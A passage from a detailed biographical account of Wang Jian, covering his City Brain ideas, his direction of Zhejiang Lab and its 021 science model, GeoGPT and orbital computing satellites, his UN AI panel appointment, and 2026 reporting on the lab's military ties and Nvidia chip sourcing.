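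For example, a taxi's position is digital but offline if it is only stored on a device in the taxi. It meets the first condition once the device sends it over the internet, the second when both the taxi company and the traffic authority can receive it, and the third when software can combine it with the positions of other taxis to work out the speed of traffic on a street. In Wang's terms, Hangzhou's cameras before 2016 were digital but not online, because their pictures never reached the software that controlled the traffic lights.

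Wang describes the internet as the infrastructure that carries data, data as a resource, and computing as what makes that resource useful. He wants companies and cities to buy computing as a utility, as he had argued at Alibaba Cloud. In an article that appears in English on HackerNoon as *City Brain cloud computing and data technology help our city think deeply*, he predicts that data will matter more than land to the development of cities. He also rejects the idea that AI will bring the "death of the Internet", saying that the data people create on the internet drives AI forward.

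That last point has held up well, since the language models that came later learned largely from text on the internet. The comparison of data with land is looser, because two departments can use the same data at once but can't build on the same plot. That is a good reason to share data. But data has no use by itself, and a city with perfect records still needs land for housing. Wang also goes too far in treating offline data as worthless. A hospital's records are valuable to its patients even if they never leave the building, and many patients would prefer to keep them there. His second condition, that data should flow freely, conflicts with privacy.

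### Westlake University and the Yunqi bodies

Wang also helped to start several institutions in Hangzhou. Westlake University's brochure *School of Engineering* names him as one of the university's seven initiators, along with Shi Yigong, Chen Shiyi, Pan Jianwei, Rao Yi, Qian Yingyi and Zhang Hui. Westlake grew out of a research institute and opened in 2018 as a small, research-focused university. A private foundation runs it with state support, an unusual arrangement in China. Shi, a structural biologist, became its first president and is more closely associated with it than Wang is. The brochure's English text describes the founders as Chinese academics who had made their careers abroad. That is true of several of the seven but not of Wang, who had spent nearly all of his career in Hangzhou and Beijing.

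The Yunqi organizations are more clearly Wang's own. According to his biography from Porchlight Books, he founded the Yunqi Academy of Engineering, a private nonprofit institute for research on City Brain, and the Yunqi Science and Technology Innovation Foundation, established in 2017. The foundation runs a free museum about the future, called 2050, and a gathering of the same name every April, meant to bring people together through science and technology. The academy helped provide the case studies for the UN-Habitat report, which is another reason to want an assessment of City Brain from people with no connection to Wang.

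### Election to the Chinese Academy of Engineering

On 22 November 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering announced that it had elected Wang as an academician, or member. Membership is the highest national honour for engineers in China. The academy holds elections every two years. Existing members and scholarly organisations nominate candidates, specialists in each field assess them, and members vote. According to Yicai Global, the academy elected 75 new academicians in 2019 and also admitted 29 foreign members. The foreign members were apparently additional to the 75, although one sentence of the article includes them in that total.

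Wang was elected to the academy for his work in cloud computing. *Keynote Speech Speaker* (2025), a conference biography from the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration, says he created a "data-centric" design for distributed cloud computing, was the first to propose computing as a public service, and directed the development of Apsara, Alibaba's cloud software. Others had proposed computing as a public service before him, though perhaps not in China, but directing an engineering project as large and risky as Apsara is the kind of achievement an academy of engineering is meant to recognise.

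Yicai Global singled out two new members, Wang and Wu Hanming, because they came from private companies. Most academicians had made their careers in universities, state research institutes or state-owned companies. Wu, chairman of the chip company EtownIP Microelectronics, was an expert in chip etching who had overseen important nanotechnology projects. Wang was the less conventional choice. His doctorate was in engineering psychology, and he had developed cloud computing for an online retailer that first needed it for its own use.

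### The reported return to Alibaba

In May 2023 Chinese media reported that Wang was returning to Alibaba. Quin, in *Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian returns to company amid sweeping business restructure*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said he had returned as a full-time employee and would take an important role in the cloud business. Alibaba had not announced his return or a job title. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. This may have given the reporter better access, but it doesn't mean the company confirmed the report.

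Alibaba had good reason to want Wang back, because its cloud business was slowing. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian to return amid unit's growth concerns* (2023) reports that the unit's revenue growth fell from 92.5% in 2018 to 7.3% in 2022. Revenue was still rising, though some later accounts have misread these figures as a collapse in revenue. The unit remained China's largest cloud provider but was losing ground to Huawei and the state-owned China Telecom. In December 2022, an outage of more than 12 hours hit government and media websites in Hong Kong and Macau. Alibaba's chief executive, Daniel Zhang, then took over the unit, which cut some prices by up to half in April 2023.

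TechNode described Wang as coming back a decade after his departure. He had left the presidency of the cloud unit in 2013 but stayed in the group as chief technology officer and then as committee chairman, so this was at most a return to the cloud business and to full-time work. He was already making the public case for that business in March 2023, when he compared AI to television and computing to electricity, and said computing was the key to technologies like ChatGPT.

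It is unclear what he did at Alibaba Cloud after May 2023, or whether he took up the role at all. The role can't have been his only full-time job for long, because the Zhejiang provincial government made him director of Zhejiang Lab in July.

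## Directing Zhejiang Lab and advising the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou that works mainly on AI and computing. The Zhejiang provincial government led its founding in September 2017, with Zhejiang University and Alibaba as partners, according to *从“参与者”到“引领者”*, an opinion piece by Zhou Guohui (2026), who took part in planning the lab. Zhou describes a form of mixed ownership in which the government provides direction and long-term support. Yicai Global names the province as the lab's sponsor and the university as its co-organiser, but doesn't list Alibaba among its backers. Alibaba is therefore a co-founder, but the lab answers to the province, and some web pages are wrong to call it an Alibaba subsidiary.

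The provincial government announced Wang's appointment as director on 18 July 2023, two months after the reports of his return to Alibaba. He was 60. The lab had 2,200 employees, and its first director, Zhu Shiqiang, had called it the largest and best-funded laboratory in the province.

### From 32 centres to eight

The lab began to reorganise in the month Wang arrived. The fullest account, *之江实验室的“二次创业”* (2026) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls this a "second founding". It relies on the lab's own staff and figures.

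The lab had 32 research centres, each with its own projects, money and people. Nobody could move resources between centres or put together a team for a large task. The lab replaced the 32 centres with eight and created four mission departments, for the computing cluster, the data hub, the scientific model and the satellites. The centres are permanent and maintain expertise and tools. A mission department draws people from several centres to deliver one large project.

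Each department has two chiefs. The technical chief oversees how the project is divided into parts and how they fit together, while the administrative chief handles resources and outside partners, according to *高能级科创平台释放策源新动能* (2026), an earlier article in the same newspaper. This arrangement is common in Chinese aerospace and defence engineering. It is meant to prevent the stalls that occur when the person who understands the design has no power over the budget.

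Wang probably shaped the reform without being its only author. The complaint about the old structure resembles the problem he had worked on at Alibaba, where capacity sat in separate units and the company wanted to pool it. But the lab's Communist Party secretary, Tong Guili, is the one who explains the reform in the newspaper, and a party secretary usually shares power with the director of a Chinese public institute.

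The main evidence that it worked is speed. The lab says it built its first cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips in 203 days and took its first satellites from approval to orbit in 287 days. Li Chao, the satellites' technical chief, told the newspaper that the old system, in which each lead researcher ran a separate project, could not have done this. He may be right, but he runs one of the new departments. Central direction also suits a satellite launch, with its clear goal and deadline, better than research whose result nobody can specify in advance.

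The lab could not match the salaries that large companies offered AI specialists, so in March 2024 it began training its own in "seed classes". Students needed only some experience with large models and basic programming. Each class trains a particular model, which takes 45 days to six months, and ends when the model is finished. One class, run with the research arm of BGI, the genomics company that the other Wang Jian co-founded, produced a human genome model called Genos. Science and Technology Daily reported in November 2026 that 35 classes had trained more than 1,600 people. In July, Zhou had said just over 600. Zhou may have counted only those with the full range of skills, or used an old figure.

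### The 021 model and the case for raw data

The lab's most ambitious AI project is 021, short for "zero to one", a foundation model for science. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The 021 model has 236 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they would take up 472 gigabytes, so holding the model would require at least six AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

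Wang set out the reasoning behind it at a conference in Beijing in 2026, and China Science Daily published an edited version of the talk as *科学基础模型不是大语言模型的一个“垂直应用”* (2026). He argued that today's language models are really "large text models", which learn from a scientific paper what the researchers wrote about their data, not what was in the data. He wants scientific data to be the model's "first-class citizen", as text is now.

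A geologist might measure the light a rock reflects at 2,000 wavelengths, but the paper may report a single feature, such as a dip near 2.2 micrometres that suggests clay. A text model has only that sentence to learn from, while a model trained on the measurements would have all 2,000 values, including patterns the geologist ignored or had no reason to look for.

The difficulty is getting the measurements into the model. A language model works on tokens, small units such as words or parts of words. A seismic wave or a spectrum has no words, so the developers have to decide how to divide it. They also have to correct for differences between instruments and keep track of units and conditions. Wang compares this work to husking rice. Text, code and measurements can then go into one mathematical space, where related items lie close together whatever form they came in. A spectrum could lie near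 the name of a mineral and its chemical formula, for example. He hopes such a model will find links between fields that specialists miss, because he thinks the boundaries between the sciences come from the limits of human understanding.

The argument for using raw data is good, but Wang's examples don't support everything he concludes from it. He cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and said that preparing the protein data took six years between its first and second versions. DeepMind presented them in 2018 and 2020, so he must have been counting from some other point. AlphaFold does show how valuable well-prepared scientific data can be, but it is a specialised system for one problem, so its success isn't evidence that a single model should cover all the sciences.

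His other main example was a discovery by Sebastian Pios, a researcher at the lab. Pios used an AI model to predict the boiling points of several molecules, and the results contradicted a 75-year-old reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong, then checked the original literature and found that the error was in the database. Wang compared this to the anomalies that, according to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, begin scientific revolutions. The finding is useful to chemists, but correcting a reference table is much less significant than a scientific revolution. Pios also confirmed the error by reading papers, which text models are good at.

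Wang was more modest about a test in which 021 helped design materials for solid-state batteries. The model made suggestions from physics, chemistry, biology and even astronomy. He said this made the design work more efficient, but gave no figure. He called it closer to free exploration than real research.

Another objection, which Wang did not address in the talk, is that a language model can analyse a spectrum without being trained on spectra, by writing a program to do it. To test whether 021 does better, the lab could train two models of the same size, one with raw data and one without, and compare them on problems neither has seen. Wang reported no such comparison.

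### GeoGPT

GeoGPT is an AI system for earth scientists that the lab released as open-source software in April 2025, at the annual meeting of the European Geosciences Union. It had served 56,000 researchers in 145 countries by July 2026, according to *探访之江实验室* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Science and Technology Daily reported that the number of researchers had passed 60,000 by November.

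These figures come from the lab and seem to be running totals. They don't show how many people use GeoGPT regularly or how often its answers are right. The newspaper also quotes two European geoscientists, Hans Thybo and Irina Artemieva, who work at a partner research centre in Zhejiang. They praise the lab for sharing its models and tools but don't comment on accuracy.

In July 2026 UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, accepted GeoGPT and two other projects from the lab into its international decade of sciences for sustainable development. Zhou treats this as recognition from a top scientific programme. The acceptance suggests that UNESCO found the projects worthwhile and suitably international, but it doesn't show how well the software works.

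GeoGPT, the lab's most widely used scientific tool, uses the kind of model that Wang considers insufficient in his argument for 021. Zhou writes that it works with general open-source models, including DeepSeek, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, all of which learned mainly from text. Wang may still be right about the next step, but GeoGPT shows that text models are already useful to scientists.

### Computers in orbit

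The Three-Body Computing Constellation is a network of satellites that run AI models in space. The first 12 launched on a single Long March 2D rocket on 14 May 2025. The project was approved 287 days earlier, at the end of July 2024. Wang had become director a year before that, so the whole project falls within his time at the lab.

An ordinary observation satellite takes pictures, stores them and sends them down when it passes over a ground station. Suppose it has collected a terabyte of images and its radio link carries one gigabit a second. Sending everything would take about 8,000 seconds (over two hours), and a pass lasts about ten minutes, so the satellite would need 13 or 14 passes. If a model on board can find the forest fires in the images, the satellite can send their locations in the first few seconds and leave the rest for later. Links between satellites also help, because a satellite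 out of reach of a ground station can pass its results to one within reach.

Nobody can repair a computer in orbit, and its power supply and cooling are limited. The model's mistakes are also harder to catch if the satellite deletes the original images to save space.

After nine months of tests, the lab reported in February 2026 that the satellites could exchange data and run models. The constellation has grown since then:

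| Date | Satellites in orbit | AI models deployed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 12 | |
| July 2026 | two more launched | 20 |
| November 2026 | 17 | 28 |

Science and Technology Daily says this is the most computing power of any space computing constellation. Even if that is true, 17 satellites can hardly come close to the computing power of the lab's cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the ground. The constellation is useful for processing data already in space, but it isn't a replacement for data centres.

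Twenty-six companies took part in the first launch, including the satellite maker Guoxing Aerospace. Partners including the chip company MetaX developed one of the satellites launched in July 2026. Wang called the cooperation priceless and said it was a new way of organising such projects. The lab also plans to open one or two test satellites a year to researchers around the world.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

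In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Wang to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve until February 2029 in a personal capacity, so Wang does not formally represent China or Zhejiang Lab. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one other member from China, Song Haitao.

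The panel assesses the opportunities, risks and effects of AI but has no regulatory power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the panel would let all countries take part in discussions of AI on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. The General Assembly asked for an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but doesn't tell governments what to do. The panel's assessments go to governments at a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

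Wang's talks in 2026 focused much more on what AI can do than on its dangers. He came closest to a warning at a conference in Beijing on 12 June, where he said that programmers were the first to feel the effect when AI learned to understand code, and that researchers can expect the same once AI understands science. His remarks, reported in 新浪网's *阿里云创始人王坚：AI 对科研的影响，与对程序员的冲击逻辑一致* (2026), don't include any proposal for responding to this effect. He has been more specific about cities. The UN-Habitat report he led in 2025 recommended public oversight and audits of important algorithms. These remarks and recommendations don't amount to a position on the questions that divide experts on AI risk, such as whether people could lose control of very capable systems.

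### The lab's military ties

On 18 November 2026 The New York Times published an investigation by Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano into how Chinese organisations obtain chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors train many AI models. They examined hundreds of public Chinese documents and interviewed more than a dozen people, according to *黃仁勳曾讚他是英雄！《紐時》揭好友王堅涉解放軍關係* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The reporters found that Zhejiang Lab had worked with Chinese military institutions.

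A postdoctoral researcher affiliated with the lab, for example, wrote a paper with scholars from a Chinese air force academy. It used computer simulation to study how to destroy or drive away a foreign aircraft carrier group that was supporting the independence of an island, presumably Taiwan. Researchers at the lab also worked on automated cyberattacks, cyber defence, finding software vulnerabilities and information warfare. Some of this work is useful for defence as well as attack, since people have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it, but the carrier study is harder to explain as civilian research.

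Newtalk doesn't connect Wang personally to that paper or give its date. He has directed the lab only since July 2023, so the paper may predate his tenure. As director, he is still responsible for any partnerships the lab maintains.

The most direct finding about him is that in 2025 he was an expert adviser to the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's leading university for science and engineering. The United States has restricted exports to the university since 2015. An advisory title can mean anything from a few meetings to real influence over research, and Newtalk gives no details of his duties. His short UN biography doesn't mention the role, but it leaves out most of his career, so the omission proves little. Still, a military advisory post is relevant to readers of an independent panel's reports.

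The Times found that some of the lab's research used Nvidia chips. Nvidia legally sold its best chips to China until 2022 and weaker versions after that, so using them is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

Alibaba has used chips supplied by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Alibaba would promise to be a customer, and Megaspeed would use the promise to raise money, buy chips and install them in other companies' data centres, where Alibaba could use them over the internet from China. A Megaspeed subsidiary ran chips for Alibaba in this way at a site in Johor, Malaysia. Two people told the Times that chips meant for such data centres were sometimes smuggled into China. But the Times said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips had gone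 from Alibaba to the lab, and it had no evidence that the carrier study used them.

Mozur was less careful on CNN the next day, when he said that "you can see these chips going to a lab" that was studying how to take Taiwan. SET News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, put the remark in its headline, and the newsletter The Intellectualist (2026) repeated the claim in December in *Nvidia Chips Used at Chinese Lab Studying Taiwan Invasion, NYT Journalist Says*. In a discussion of Megaspeed, "these chips" sounds like Megaspeed's chips, but the written investigation left open whether those chips went to the lab. His description of the lab is also too sweeping, since it runs satellites and serves geologists too.

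Alibaba called the report groundless, denied providing services to the military and said that Alibaba Cloud's terms forbid military use. Its denial addresses the accusation against Alibaba, but not the findings about the lab, which is a separate institution. Megaspeed's chief executive, James Tan, said that investigations were continuing and had reached no conclusion. Newtalk also carries a reply from Nvidia, but none from Wang, the lab or the UN.

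A few days later, on 23 November, the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to supply them and will normally not get one. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) names all seven, which include Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but not Zhejiang Lab. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", denied diverting any restricted chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). The US decision is based on a risk of diversion and is not a criminal conviction. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed in late November.

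### Present posts

It is unclear whether Wang still has a role at Alibaba, or whether his advisory role at the defence university continued after 2025. His confirmed positions as of December 2026 are:

- **Since November 2019:** member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.
- **Since July 2023:** director of Zhejiang Lab.
- **February 2026 to February 2029:** member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
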